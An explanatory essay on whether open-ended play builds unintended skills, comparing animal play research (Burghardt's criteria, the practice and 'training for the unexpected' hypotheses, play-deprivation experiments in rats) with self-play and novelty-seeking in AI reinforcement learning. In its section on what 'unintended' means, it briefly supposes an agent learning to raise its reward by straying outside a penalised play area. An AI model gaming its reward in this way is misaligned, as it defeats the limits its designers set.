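# Does open-ended play in training build skills that nobody intended?

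## What play is, and what resembles it in AI training

Biologists have recorded play in many mammals and birds, and in fewer reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects. They usually sort it into locomotor play (running, leaping, twisting), object play (carrying, shaking or biting things) and social play (chasing and wrestling), though one bout can mix all three. Young mammals do most of the playing among mammals. Biologists have argued for more than a century about what play trains, and some doubt that it trains anything.

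Some AI programs learn by competing against copies of themselves or by searching a simulated world for anything new. Designers have sometimes found abilities in these programs that nobody had asked for. How closely this training resembles a kitten's play depends on the definition of play.

### Burghardt's criteria

For a long time researchers relied on their own impressions to identify play, so they saw it more readily in animals that were more like people. Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, give the example of young cockroaches, which spar using the movements of serious fighting but without its usual outcomes. Researchers declined to call this play, although almost anyone would if two puppies did the same.

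Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, drew up five criteria to reduce that bias. As Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, sets them out, a behaviour counts as play only if it meets all five, each in at least one respect:

1. The behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs. Some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
2. The animal does it for its own sake. Burghardt's wording is a string of alternatives: spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or autotelic (the technical word for "done for its own sake").
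3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. The animal may leave it unfinished, exaggerate it, perform it clumsily, or perform it at an earlier age.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigid form.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free of serious stress, with no strong competing urge such as hunger or fear of a predator. Mild stress, including boredom, may even encourage it.

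A kitten with a piece of string meets the criteria for play. It stalks and pounces without being coaxed, as a hunting cat would, but the string is not food. Its leaps are larger than a hunt needs, and it stops short of killing and eating. Then it starts again from a new angle. It does all this when it is warm and fed.

A tiger pacing its cage is harder to distinguish from play, because pacing is also repeated and has no evident use. *Behavior of wild tigers in captivity at the Central Zoo, Nepal* defines pacing as movement along a fixed path for at least three cycles in a row, without an apparent goal. That rigidity counts against calling it play. The tigers' repetitive behaviours were also more frequent when visitors were present, which the study links to stress, and stress is probably the better reason for ruling pacing out. According to *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment*, a review of welfare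 measures, such behaviours may be less invariant than researchers once assumed, and newer definitions are based on their causes, including frustration and disorders of the nervous system.

An animal that meets a new object may sniff it, turn it over and bite it. It may be relaxed and acting unprompted, but the behaviour has an immediate use, because the animal is finding out whether the object is food, a danger or neither. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, distinguish this exploration from object play by what the animal gets out of the object. An animal that explores a melon becomes familiar with it and may eat it, while one that plays with the melon may already know it well, and creates a new uncertain situation by rolling it or trying to balance on it.

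In practice, there is no sharp boundary between exploration and play, so researchers have to choose one. In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025) used a scale from 0 to 4. Holding an object near the mouth scored 0, and exploring it with the arms scored 1. Releasing the object and grasping it again scored 2 if it happened once, 3 ("play-like") if it happened two to five times without a break, and 4 ("play") if it happened more than five times. Three of their nine octopuses learned to unscrew a test tube for the shrimp inside, and all three then let the floating cap drift off and caught it again often enough to score 4. The cut-off between 3 and 4 makes observations comparable, but a different one would also have been defensible.

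The criteria have other weaknesses. Pellis and Pellis note that adults of some species gain immediate benefits from play, which makes "not fully functional" hard to judge, and that play can itself reduce stress. In their account, a species can also meet the criteria barely or by a wide margin. Not everyone in the field uses these criteria. Miller (2017), in *Creating a common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research*, compared the definitions that 16 specialists in human and animal play brought to a workshop. A quarter cited Burghardt, the most frequently cited author, but most supplied their own definition. The most common element, in 11 of the 16, was that play is rewarding or pleasurable.

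Pleasure is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish, so Burghardt made it one option among several rather than a requirement. The criteria therefore cover animals very unlike kittens, including a young Komodo dragon that shook old shoes as a dog shakes a slipper. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London reported in *First ever study shows bumble bees play* that bees repeatedly rolled balls without training or food. One can also apply the criteria to a machine without first settling whether it enjoys anything.

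### Why play puzzles biologists

Most behaviour has a visible benefit. Foraging provides energy and courtship leads to offspring. Mallpress and Špinka (2023) point out in *The practicality of practice* that play is defined partly by the absence of such benefits, yet its drawbacks are easy to see.

An animal at play burns energy and is not feeding or resting. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi cite work on young Assamese macaques in which investment in locomotor play reduced growth, more so in males, who play more. They also report a count of 102 sea lion attacks on young South American fur seals. Of these attacks, 26 ended in a kill, and 85% of those kills (about 22) came while the young seals were playing in tidal pools. On its own, this does not show that play made the seals easier to catch, because if they spend most of their time in the pools playing, most kills would happen during play anyway.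 Mallpress and Špinka point out that foraging animals have to go where the food is, while a playing animal can choose a safe place and a quiet moment, so play may be riskier than sleep but safer than foraging.

*The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* gives the usual inference that natural selection can favour playfulness only if its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. Karl Groos proposed in the 1890s that the benefit is practice for adult life, and many later theories are variants of this. Play could also be a by-product of selection for something else. Burghardt's criteria are compatible with both explanations, because they require play to be less than fully functional when it occurs but don't rule out later benefits.

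### Four terms from AI training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. After each action, the situation changes and a rule the designers wrote returns a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is usually to increase the total reward over time, not just the next reward. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, that total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward rule can be very short. In the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the hiding team gets +1 when all its members are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the reverse.

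Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate its appeal with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing more to learn. Add a second player with white stones and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. In self-play the second player improves in step with the first, so the opponent is never too strong or too weak to learn from. Any weakness the agent learns to exploit is also its own, so it then has to repair it.

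The result is an autocurriculum, a sequence of problems that learning agents create for one another as they adapt, without a designer setting them. The problems may get harder, but neither harder problems nor new ones are guaranteed. Leibo and colleagues give the counterexample of rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best reply to the other keeps changing but the same three problems repeat in a cycle. Something similar can happen in a richer game if agents forget how to beat old strategies, so successful systems usually train against a varied set of past versions as well as the latest one.

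Intrinsic motivation replaces or supplements the external reward with one computed from novelty, surprise or learning progress. Some methods count how often the agent has visited each situation and give a bonus for rarely visited ones. Others have the agent predict what will happen next and reward it when the prediction is wrong. In both cases, the agent can earn reward without a score or task.

None of these is play merely because it involves games. Reinforcement learning is a way of adjusting behaviour, and whether the result looks like play depends on what the reward is for. The criteria for play apply to behaviour, so they don't apply to an autocurriculum, which is a sequence of problems. But two young animals that wrestle daily and improve together might well generate an autocurriculum.

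Self-play for a win reward fits Burghardt's criteria for play poorly. The agent certainly repeats its behaviour with variation, but the reward counts winning moves, so those moves are fully functional in the only world the agent has. There is often no serious version for the behaviour to differ from, because the agent trains on the same game it is meant to play. Freedom from hunger and fear has no clear meaning for such a program. The agent fails most plainly on "done for its own sake", because it is rewarded for winning rather than for playing. Burghardt's list of alternatives for this criterion does include "reinforcing", which could describe how the agent is trained, but the point of the criterion, in Burghardt's words, is that "the play performance is its own gratification, not the putative end or goal" (quoted in Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026, *Is this machine playing?*).

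Novelty-seeking comes closer to play because the reward comes from the activity itself. Cloos and colleagues object that an engineered signal still defines progress in such systems. That is true, but the same objection might rule out a kitten's play, because natural selection presumably built whatever makes it rewarding. A more serious problem is that a novelty bonus resembles inspecting a new object more than playing with it. A bonus based on counting visits shrinks as things become familiar, just as an animal loses interest in a box it has finished sniffing. Rewarding surprise may be closer to play, since an agent could keep earning the reward by making familiar objects behave unpredictably. The closest candidates so far may be the agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island with no task and no reward.

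### What "unintended" can mean

Natural selection has no designer, so a young animal's skills cannot exceed anyone's intentions, though they may be broader or narrower than a biologist expected. In this comparison, only AI training has designers whose intentions a skill could exceed, and "unintended" covers at least four different situations there.

A skill is unrewarded if the designers attached no points to the skill itself. The hide-and-seek agents earned no points for building shelters out of boxes, but training still favoured it because shelters helped them win. A skill is unforeseen if the designers did not expect it. Some of the island agents discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the simulator's builders had not known was possible. A skill is unwanted if the designers would rather the agent lacked it. Baker and colleagues set a penalty of 10 points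 for straying too far outside the play area, and an agent that learned to increase its total reward by straying anyway would have acquired an unwanted skill. A skill is unmeasured if no test covers it. The same researchers wrote tests for abilities they thought their agents might develop, such as navigation and construction, and an ability they had not thought of would not have shown up in the scores.

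A skill can be unintended in one of these senses but not in another. The island's designers included a hidden way to make extra blocks to see whether agents would find it. They didn't reward the technique, but they did foresee it. Designers may also welcome a skill they didn't foresee, or expect one they don't want. Evidence that a skill was unintended in one sense is therefore weak evidence about the others.

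### Three questions in one

Whether open-ended play builds skills that nobody intended is really several questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One question is whether play teaches anything lasting. A kitten might chase string for months without hunting any better, and an agent in self-play can lose a strategy it once had. To answer this, researchers have to compare similar learners that played different amounts or not at all, and check them again after the play has stopped.

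Another question is whether skills learned in a game carry over to other tasks. Transfer means better or faster performance on one task because of earlier training on another. An agent that does well on a new task after self-play shows transfer only if it does better than an otherwise similar agent without the self-play. Similarly, a playful animal may grow into a capable adult because it was healthier from the start, rather than because it played.

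The last is whether tests would show it. An animal or a program can have a latent skill, which stays hidden until a situation calls for it. To test for the skill, someone has to think of that situation, which is hardest when nobody foresaw the skill. A low score may mean that the skill is missing or that the test never required it.

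## The view that play practises adult skills

The practice hypothesis is the view that play exercises particular skills an animal needs in adult life, such as hunting, fighting or escape. Mallpress and Špinka call it perhaps the most common account of what play is for. It is appealing because a kitten chasing string looks like a cat learning to hunt. It is harder to tell whether the kitten is learning anything, and people who favour the hypothesis disagree about what the skill would be.

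### Groos's argument

When Karl Groos took up the subject in the 1890s, the leading explanation of play was Herbert Spencer's theory that well-fed animals discharge leftover energy by imitating their own serious activities. Groos objected in *The Play of Animals* that young animals play before they have any serious activities to imitate. A nestling tries its wings before it leaves the nest, and the director of the Frankfurt zoo had told Groos of an antelope practising leaps at six weeks old.

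Groos also noticed that spare energy might explain why an animal plays, but not why all the members of a species play in the same way. Animals also play when they have little energy to spare. Two young dogs that have raced around a garden until they are exhausted will start again as soon as one has enough breath to grab the other's leg. Groos concluded that play comes from the same instincts that drive adult hunting and fighting, which appear before the animal has any serious need of them.

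Groos explained this early appearance by natural selection. An instinct that has to work perfectly the first time must be inherited in detail, but a rougher one will do if the animal can improve it through experience, and selection can then favour intelligence instead. The animal needs that experience before its life depends on the instinct. Without play, Groos thought, an adult would have had far too little practice at running, springing on prey and fleeing from enemies, and its muscles and skeleton would be underdeveloped too. He even suggested that this is partly why animals have a childhood, writing that a young animal "has a period of youth because he must play".

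Any theory of play has to account for the point about species, but it shows only that play and serious behaviour draw on the same inherited patterns. If play were a by-product of instincts that mature a little early, kittens would still pounce and puppies would still shake things, whether or not this made them better hunters. Groos inferred the benefit from the resemblance between play and adult behaviour, and did not test it.

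Play can closely resemble adult behaviour. The slow loris, a small nocturnal animal, is the only venomous primate. To prepare a venomous bite, it hangs by its feet, raises its arms over its head, and mixes saliva with a secretion from a gland on its arm. In *Risky Business*, Barrett, Campera and colleagues (2021) recorded 663 play events among wild lorises in Java between 2012 and 2020. The animals usually wrestled while hanging by their feet, as fighting adults do. They aimed their play bites mostly at the head and neck, which are also the most common targets of venomous bites.

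Learning in real fights would be dangerous for a loris. In an earlier long-term study, about a fifth of the lorises that researchers caught had fresh bite wounds, and some had lost ears or digits. Among infants and juveniles, Barrett and colleagues found wounds in only 4 of 55 captures, all of them minor. So play let young lorises grapple in the fighting posture with little risk of injury. But the researchers had predicted that if play refines fighting skill, young lorises would choose siblings, who are closest to them in age and strength, and 62% of the play was with adults. The researchers concluded only that they could not rule out practice for venomous fights.

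### Muscles, nerves and timing

According to the motor-training version of the hypothesis, juvenile play develops the muscles and nervous system that adult movement depends on. Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010), in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, trace the idea to Brownlee in 1954. The early suggestion, according to *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, was that play builds and maintains muscles that an animal rarely uses but needs when it has to fight or escape.

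The biologist John Byers gave three reasons to doubt that play is a way of getting into shape, according to American Scientist's review of a 1998 book he co-edited. First, the bodily effects of exercise often fade quickly. Second, young animals do not seem to play in the right way, or for long enough, to produce a training effect. Third, fitness matters throughout life, so adults should play as much as the young if fitness were the purpose of play.

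Byers proposed instead that play has its effect during a sensitive period, while the nervous system is still developing. A growing brain forms more connections than it will keep, then prunes the excess. In 1995 Byers and a colleague, Walker, compared the timing of play with that of this process in the cerebellum, which is critical for skilled movement. In rats, mice and cats, juvenile play peaked at roughly the same time as the pruning, and also when the nerve cells that control muscles take on their adult form. Rats do most of their play fighting between about 30 and 40 days after birth. A sensitive period would explain why play is concentrated in youth, and why its effects could last when those of ordinary exercise do not.

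As Pellis and colleagues point out, this is still only a coincidence in time, and much else happens to a rat at five weeks old. They add that one of the three species played mostly alone, while the others played mostly with companions. If both kinds of play shape the cerebellum, it isn't clear which part of the experience shapes it. And since some species never play and still develop working brains, play could at most refine a process that goes ahead without it.

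Comparisons between species have a similar weakness. *The coevolution of play and the cortico-cerebellar system in primates* reports that primates that play more tend to have a relatively larger cortico-cerebellar system, the network linking the cerebellum with the cortex. Unrelated brain structures did not show this association, which is some reason to take it seriously. But the causation could run the other way, because play is complex behaviour and may need a larger system to produce it. The researchers think this unlikely, though they acknowledge that their analysis was purely correlational.

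### Why not practise by doing the real thing?

Even if animals need practice, they may not need to get it through play. A young cat that hunts mice gets more realistic practice than one that chases string, and it sometimes gets food as well. Mallpress and Špinka built a mathematical model to find out whether play could still be worthwhile. They deliberately made play less effective for learning in most versions of the model, and more tiring in all of them.

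The model follows a young mammal from the age at which it can move around freely until sexual maturity, in 200 time steps. At any moment three numbers describe its state: its energy reserves (from 0 to 300), its ability (from 0 to 100) and the time. The steps represent only spare time, after the animal has slept, groomed and eaten enough to maintain itself. In each one it forages, plays or rests. It starves if its reserves reach zero. For the first 50 steps it has some protection against this, because a parent also provides 3 units of energy with probability 0.7. The default values for the three choices are:

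| Choice | Energy cost | Energy gained | Chance that ability rises by 1 | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 2 | 5, with probability 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Play | 3 | None | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Rest | 1 | None | None | 0.0001 |

Mallpress and Špinka used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end to find the best choice in every state. In the simpler versions, an animal scores 1 if it reaches the end with at least 150 units of energy, which is enough to breed, and 0 if it does not. Suppose it has 151 units and one choice left. Its best choice is to rest, because it then finishes with 150 and is almost certain to score 1. If it plays, it finishes with 148 and scores 0. If it forages, it finishes with 154 or 149, so its expected score is about 0.70.

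With two choices left and the same 151 units, resting is a mistake. The animal would drop to 150 and then have to forage successfully on its last step, which again gives it an expected score of about 0.70. If it forages straight away, its expected score is about 0.91, because it can try again if it fails. (These figures use the values in the table and leave out any effect of ability.) The values two steps from the end therefore depend on those one step from the end, and the calculation continues this way back to the start.

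Ability enters in the same way. After weaning, the value of playing with energy x and ability a at time t is

U_play(x, a, t) = (1 − 0.0002) × [0.5 × U\*(x − 3, a + 1, t + 1) + 0.5 × U\*(x − 3, a, t + 1)]

where U\* is the value of a state if the animal makes the best choice from then on. In words, the animal almost certainly survives, loses 3 units of energy and has an even chance of gaining a point of ability. Play is the right choice when this comes to more than the equivalent sums for foraging and resting. Once they had the best choice for every state, Mallpress and Špinka ran the model forwards, usually from 100 units of energy and no ability, to see how often animals would actually play.

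In this model, play's advantage is that it is safer than foraging. An animal needs two steps of play, on average, to gain a point of ability, at a total death risk of 0.0004. Foraging takes 1.25 steps per point, at a total risk of 0.0025. Play therefore yields 6.25 times as much ability per unit of risk. Over the 50 steps before weaning, an animal that only played would gain about 25 points with a 1% chance of dying, while one that only foraged would gain about 40 points with a chance of nearly 10%.

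The two steps of play use up 6 units of energy, whereas the 1.25 steps of foraging bring in almost 2 units net. The animal has enough energy to play a good deal while its parent provides an average of 2.1 units per step, but often doesn't once it has to feed itself.

The effect of play depends on what the ability is for, so Mallpress and Špinka tried four purposes. They counted play as present if it made up at least 5% of the animal's free choices, and varied one value at a time to see when play fell below that threshold.

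| What ability improves | Typical animal | When play occurs | Some conditions under which play disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding predators while foraging | Gazelle | In every free choice for the first 50 steps, then less often until about step 150 | When foraging is less than about six times as deadly as play for a beginner |
| Success in foraging | Wildcat | In about 40% of animals for the first 30 steps, and almost never after weaning | When a beginner succeeds more than 10% of the time, or when play is slightly more costly or less instructive |
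| Chance of breeding, with play as the only practice | Rat | In at least 20% of animals throughout, and about 60% near maturity | When play teaches almost nothing, when foraging brings in too little energy or costs too much, or when an animal with no ability already has more than a 75% chance of breeding |
| Chance of breeding, with foraging as better practice | Wolf | From step 25, increasingly until about step 150 | When play is very ineffective, or when energy above the breeding threshold is also valuable |

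The rat version is the least informative because, as Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge, it is unsurprising that animals play if play is the only way to learn something useful. The gazelle and wolf versions support their case better, because the animals in them play even though foraging would teach them faster.

The wildcat version is much more fragile. A beginner in it catches food only one time in ten, so each attempt loses 1.5 units of energy on average, and it doesn't break even until its ability reaches about 38. Play can compete because foraging is such a poor option at first. But play falls below the 5% mark if it costs more than 3 units or improves ability less than half the time. It also does so if the parent stops providing before step 10 or continues after step 50. Most of these limits are the default values themselves, so slightly less favourable assumptions are enough to remove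 play. (The highest death risk listed for play, 0.00015, is actually below the default of 0.0002, which suggests that the limits are approximate.)

The narrowest range belongs to cats, which is awkward because kittens are the example most people have in mind. The hypothesis could still hold for cats, since kittens begin as incompetent hunters whose mothers feed them. But the case for cats depends on getting several numbers right, and the model uses round figures rather than measurements from any species.

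The predicted timing also doesn't closely match the timing observed in animals. In several mammals, play increases, peaks around weaning and then declines. Only the wolf version of the model produces a similar pattern, although the model starts after the earliest play and so may miss part of the pattern. All the versions also assume that play is safer than foraging, which may be wrong for some species. Fur seals may be one exception, because sea lions catch their young playing in tidal pools.

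Mallpress and Špinka assume in their model that play improves ability, so, as they accept, the model cannot be used to show that play does so. They do show that selection could favour play even if it were less effective and more tiring practice than the real activity. That answers the objection about hunting mice, provided that play does improve ability.

Another objection still holds, because the arithmetic doesn't require the safe option to be play. The results would be the same for a kitten that drilled a single pounce over and over. Loizos, who reviewed primate play in 1967, saw "no reason why the animal should not just practise". Athletes improve through repetitive drills, and play, with its exaggerated and constantly changing movements, looks like an inefficient way to improve the same skills.

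Mallpress and Špinka offer some answers, which they describe as speculation. Prey and rivals resist, and the ground is often uneven, so an animal that had rehearsed one ideal movement might be badly prepared for a real hunt. Varied play could train abilities such as reaction time and judgement along with the movement itself. It might also lead the animal to discover useful actions that a drill would leave out. These suggestions are reasonable, but they change the hypothesis. A kitten that benefits in these ways gains general competence, so the argument no longer depends on how closely pouncing on string resembles pouncing on a mouse.

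### What animals compete for in play fights

*Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review from the University of Lethbridge, calls the view that play fighting is combat practice "either wrong or incomplete at best". Play fighting ought to be one of the best cases for the practice hypothesis, because it looks so much like fighting. In the 1970s Owen Aldis filmed it in a range of mammals and found that in many species the animals were trying to bite each other on the same parts of the body that they would bite in a serious fight. The review credits this discovery with strengthening the practice view, but disputes that view largely because of later findings in rodents.

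In a serious fight, rats try to bite the lower back and flanks, or the front of the face. In a play fight, they compete to nuzzle the nape of the neck gently with their snouts. If a rat does not defend its nape, the attacker nuzzles it briefly and leaps away. Numbing either the snout or the nape suppresses play. The nape is evidently the target, and it is also where a male makes contact with a female before mating.

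The same is true of the rat's relatives. In serious fights, all the species in this family that researchers have compared attack the same parts of the body as rats do. The species that play, however, target the part that they contact in courtship. Deer mice nuzzle the nape, and Djungarian hamsters lick the mouth. Some primates also compete to groom or mount each other when they play.

A different target requires different moves. A rat in a serious fight may turn side-on to its opponent as part of an attack, but in play it uses the same move in defence. If rats were rehearsing combat, they would be practising attacks on the wrong part of the body and learning to defend with some of the moves they need for attack.

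Play fighting in rats doesn't fit the idea of courtship practice very well either. An unwilling female usually runs away from a male. She turns to face him only if he corners her, seldom rolls onto her back, and does not counterattack his nape. But in play, rats of both sexes most often defend themselves by turning to face the attacker, usually ending up on their backs, and they frequently counterattack. Among Richardson's ground squirrels, competition to mount the partner makes up about 80% of play fights in females as well as males, although mounting is typically male behaviour in adults.

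Spotted hyenas raise a different difficulty for Groos's argument that play comes before the serious activity and prepares the animal for it. Hyena cubs begin serious fighting at the same age as play fighting, and they can already do each other serious harm. They might still learn something from the play, but it can't prepare them for their first real fight.

Play may still be combat practice in some species. Young pigs slash at each other's faces and shoulders in play, using the same targets and tactics as in serious fights and holding back very little. Macaques bite the same places in play as in serious fights. *Play fighting revisited* accepts that play could be useful practice where the resemblance is this close. But a trait can have benefits it didn't evolve to provide, so the paper requires evidence that selection shaped the details of play for combat practice before calling that its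 function. The slow lorises come closer to meeting this standard than the rats do, although the lorises' choice of partners complicates the case.

Defenders of the practice hypothesis also reply that play may train social skills rather than fighting moves. For play to continue, both animals need some chance to attack. A degu, a South American rodent, may kick its partner off its feet in play and then wait for it to get up, whereas in a serious fight it would rush in to bite. Pigs press their advantage until the loser flees or submits, but in about 30% of cases the loser then attacks the winner. To keep a bout going, an animal has to watch its partner, recognise its signals and adjust its own behaviour. That could be practice for dealing with others as an adult, whichever part of the body the players target.

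*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023) favours this interpretation. It reports that male rats deprived of play when young were more aggressive as adults, and argues that they would have been less aggressive if play were simply combat practice. That inference is questionable, because an animal that fights poorly might still be quick to attack. But the result makes sense if the rats had not learned how to respond to other rats.

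Some evidence also suggests that animals want a contest, not just contact. Rats keep attacking the nape of a partner that drugs have made unresponsive, but less and less often as they get used to it. When warthogs approached a sitting partner to play, they ignored its exposed shoulder more than 80% of the time, even though they usually compete for the shoulder. They pushed against its face until it stood up and wrestled. An animal that seeks out resistance gets plenty of experience of a partner's reactions, but that does not establish that it learns from them.

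This reply can accommodate almost anything. Two researchers who watched young rhesus monkeys in the same population came to different conclusions in the late 1970s. Symons thought the monkeys were rehearsing combat, while Levy thought they were learning the skills that hold a group together. If practice covers any skill an adult might use, both were describing practice, and it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis.

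The reply is easier to test if it is specifically about taking turns. Rats whose partners rarely let them reverse roles should then be less socially skilled than rats that play just as much with partners that let them do so more often. The reply would still apply only to social play. A kitten playing alone with a piece of string has no partner whose behaviour it can learn to read, so any practice it gets must be for something else.

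## The view that play prepares animals for the unexpected

Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) suggested in *Mammalian Play* that play teaches animals to recover, physically and emotionally, from a sudden loss of control. They called this hypothesis "training for the unexpected". A kitten that leaps at a string, for example, will sometimes miss, land badly and have to scramble back onto its feet. If play is practice for hunting, the bad landing is just a failed attempt, but under this hypothesis it may be the useful part.

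### The argument

Wild animals sometimes lose control of their bodies. A fleeing gazelle stumbles, a branch breaks under a monkey, or a rival knocks a young male off his feet. These accidents differ so much that no single practiced movement could deal with them all. The animal has to improvise, combining familiar movements with awkward ones until it is upright again. It also has to stay fairly calm, because an animal that panics or freezes may miss its chance to escape.

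An animal could learn both skills from real accidents, but these are rare and can be fatal. Play provides similar experience with less risk. A lamb that falls over in a quiet meadow can get up and do it again a minute later. Špinka and colleagues therefore proposed that animals seek to lose control in play.

The argument is more persuasive for movement than for emotion. An awkward landing poses much the same mechanical problem whether or not a predator is nearby. But the lamb risks little when it falls in play, so it also has little to fear. Play has to be safe enough to be worthwhile and still alarming enough to teach an animal to cope with alarm. Mild surprises might meet both requirements. *How play makes for a more adaptable brain* (2014) takes this view, arguing that play lets young animals experience loss of control and unpredictable events in a rewarding setting. Experiments would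 have to test whether what the animals learn still helps them when they are really afraid.

### Self-handicapping

To get this training, an animal has to create its own difficulties. Špinka and colleagues call this self-handicapping, which means deliberately giving up control or advantage during play. A young goat may twist in mid-leap so that it cannot land neatly, and a piglet may toss its head as it runs. A large dog may roll onto its back under a much smaller one. A young rat that has pinned its partner often stands on it with all four feet instead of keeping its hind feet on the ground, which makes it easy to topple.

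Špinka and colleagues describe play as rapid switching between controlled movements, much like those of serious behaviour, and movements that lead to a brief loss of control. A goat, for example, runs normally, leaps with a twist, staggers, and runs normally again. An animal that only flailed would get no practice at recovering. The switching would explain why play looks so much like hunting or fighting but includes movements that no competent hunter or fighter would make. The researchers also suggest that switching is mentally demanding, which would limit play to certain species and ages, and that the emotional state behind it is what people call having fun.

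Self-handicapping has other possible explanations. The large dog may roll over to keep its small partner from giving up, in which case any training is incidental. Solitary play is better evidence, since a goat leaping alone has no partner to encourage. But young animals are clumsy, and an observer can't easily tell whether a goat gave up control or never had it. A skilled animal that still adds the twist would be more convincing than a beginner that does.

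### How exploration differs from play

Špinka and colleagues distinguish exploration, which helps an animal learn to avoid trouble, from play, which helps it learn to get out of trouble. A young monkey that tests a branch with one hand learns whether the branch will hold. If it then swings from the branch until it loses its grip, it learns what to do when it falls.

Exploration in this sense eventually ends, because an animal probably doesn't need to keep testing a branch that has held ten times. Play can continue as long as the animal can find new ways to get into difficulty.

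If the hypothesis is right, play should also have broader and longer-lasting effects than exploration. An animal that explores a branch learns about that branch, which is no help in another tree or after the branch rots. Play would teach it to catch itself when it falls, which should be useful in any tree.

### Where the predictions differ from those of practice

Špinka and colleagues drew 24 predictions from their hypothesis and compared them with the existing evidence and with the predictions of four rival accounts. They argued that the hypothesis could explain features of play that had been puzzling. Many observations fit both this hypothesis and the practice hypothesis, so the useful predictions are those on which the two differ.

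If play is practice for a skill, an animal should try to perform that skill well and become more reliable at it over time, whereas an animal training for the unexpected should keep making things hard for itself, and its play need not match any particular adult skill. Rats aim at different targets when they play-fight than when they fight seriously. This is hard to explain if play is practice, but it fits with training for the unexpected, because a rat can lose its balance and recover whichever target it aims at. However, matching targets would also have been consistent with training for the unexpected, so this evidence supports that hypothesis only weakly.

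The view also predicts that novel or unexpected things should prompt play. If play were a drill, it would need no novelty and might even go better without it. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) reports that pigs play more with objects and run about more when they get straw every day, and that calves run and jump more when they have brushes, hanging ropes and other objects they like. These results are consistent with the prediction, but straw also makes a better floor for running, and a more comfortable animal may play more for that reason alone.

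The hypothesis also implies that play should be contagious. In *Heightened Play following Play Observation in the Absence of 22-kHz Calls* (2026), researchers isolated pairs of young male rats for 30 to 270 minutes, then let them watch another pair. Some watched very playful rats, which had spent the previous 24 hours alone, and others watched less playful ones. The study reports heightened play after observation. The view that play is practice does not obviously predict this result but is compatible with it, because seeing others play might simply indicate that it is safe to play.

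The most important prediction of this view is that an animal that has not played should manage routine tasks well enough but do badly when something goes wrong, even in situations that look nothing like the play it missed. It should also be more upset by these setbacks than an animal that has played. If play trains particular skills rather than recovery, the animal that has not played should be worse at those skills.

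Even if the prediction is right, the effect may be small. Špinka and colleagues conceded that the benefits of play are probably low, because animals give it up in hard times. Stark (2021), in *The Role of Play-Derived Experiences*, notes that wild animals go to great lengths to play, but play less or stop when resources are scarce. If missing play were very harmful, they would probably keep playing for longer. However, a hungry animal may stop doing something valuable because finding food is more urgent. In Mallpress and Špinka's model of practice, animals short of energy often don't play even though playing would improve their ability. The concession is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may appear.

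### Taking play away from rats

Most of the experimental evidence comes from laboratory rats, which play mostly during a few weeks of youth. Researchers can prevent play for just that period, house the rats with others again, and test them as adults. In a typical experiment, the rats live alone from weaning, at about three weeks old, until about six weeks old.

The main objection is that isolation removes much more than play. An isolated rat also goes without grooming, warmth and the sight and smell of other rats. Any later problem could result from stress or loneliness rather than the lack of play. In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues also point out that many earlier studies kept the rats alone right up to the adult tests, so the results could reflect isolation in adulthood rather than in youth.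 They add that most studies used only one sex, usually males.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce play without removing all company:

| Design | What the young rat still has | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation with an hour of play a day | A daily hour with another rat | The hour provides company as well as play |
| A perforated divider down the middle of the cage | The sight, sound and smell of a partner, and some touch | It also loses grooming and some space |
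| An adult cage-mate | Full contact with another rat | An adult is a different kind of companion, and living with one may be stressful |
| A cage-mate of the same age from a strain that plays little | Full contact with another young rat | The strains may differ in more than playfulness |

Each of these designs has different faults. If rats with a divider and rats with an unplayful partner show the same problem, neither the lack of space nor the peculiarities of one strain can easily explain it.

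### Coping when the rules change

Reversal learning is the easiest way to test the prediction about unexpected events. An animal learns that one response earns a reward. The experimenter then moves the reward to a different response without warning and records how quickly the animal adapts. The task involves no wrestling, chasing or other rats, so practice of social or fighting skills would not easily explain a benefit from play.

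According to St John Wallis and colleagues, rats isolated when young behaved more rigidly after such a reversal. In one experiment they review, the deprived rats tended to repeat earlier choices, while other rats adjusted according to whether their last choice had been rewarded. An hour of social play a day partly restored the deprived rats' flexibility. This is better evidence than isolation alone, because the rats still spent the other 23 hours by themselves. But the hour of company might have helped them even without wrestling.

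The same deprived rats had weaker inhibitory signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps an animal to stop one response and try another. The daily hour of play made the rats' behaviour less rigid but did not restore these signals, so something else must have contributed to the improvement. Either an hour was too little for the brain to develop normally, or the weaker signals were an effect of isolation.

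Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga (2023) recorded from neurons in rats that had gone without play between 21 and 42 days of age. Inhibition fell in the medial prefrontal cortex during the deprivation, but in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex it fell only afterwards. Researchers who examine only one region at one age could therefore miss an effect or misjudge its size.

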